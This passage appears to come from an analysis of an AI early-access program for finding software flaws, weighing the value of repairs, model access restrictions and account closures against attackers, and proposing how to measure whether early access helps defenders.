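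The repairs are a larger benefit, but their value is harder to estimate. Each one protects whoever installs it from attacks through that flaw. But Murphy and Stone argue that attackers already have more flaws available than they can exploit, so losing one may lead them to use another. Nobody knows how many of the repaired flaws an attacker would have found.

Restrictions on the strongest models may have kept some attackers away from them. None of the attackers in Anthropic's 2026 threat report had used the company's most capable models. The restrictions may have worked, but it is also possible that weaker models were good enough for the attackers' purposes or that people misusing the strongest models escaped notice. The effect of closing accounts is also unclear, because companies rarely learn whether an attacker gave up or moved to another service.

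In the short term, defenders may still fall further behind. According to CyberScoop, a joint report by the security groups Cloud Security Alliance, SANS Institute and OWASP concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers using AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders could repair them. Glasswing's growing backlog makes this forecast plausible.

A better test of early access would compare how often attackers succeed against software that defenders searched early and against similar software they did not. The comparison would need to account for existing defenses, because Glasswing's partners include some of the best-defended companies in the world and might have suffered fewer successful attacks even without the model. Researchers would also need to know how quickly people installed the fixes, which Anthropic's published counts do not include.
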